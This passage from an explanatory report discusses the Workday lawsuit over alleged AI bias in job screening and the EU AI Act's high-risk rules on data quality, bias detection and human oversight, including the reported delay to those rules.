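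*Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, June 2026) reports an applicant's allegation that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. The 2024 and 2025 rulings decided only which claims could go forward, not whether the software discriminated or judged applicants inaccurately. The agency theory could still matter a great deal, because it would let a court examine a vendor whose tools affect the same person's chances at many employers.

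### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the developers and users of AI systems directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Developers of systems for these uses must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also look for and take steps to prevent biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law.

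The requirements about errors and representativeness reflect the accuracy view. The requirement to look for bias goes further, because even accurate data can lead to unlawful discrimination, as sex-based life insurance tables did after 2012. But the Act largely relies on other laws to define discrimination, so it sets no general rule for when using an accurate pattern becomes unlawful. The Act also requires human oversight, which is closer to Narayanan's concern with the whole decision process.

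These high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers have reportedly postponed them. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027 at the latest. Developers can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each, so once the rules apply, they will be able to process sensitive data such as ethnicity if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.
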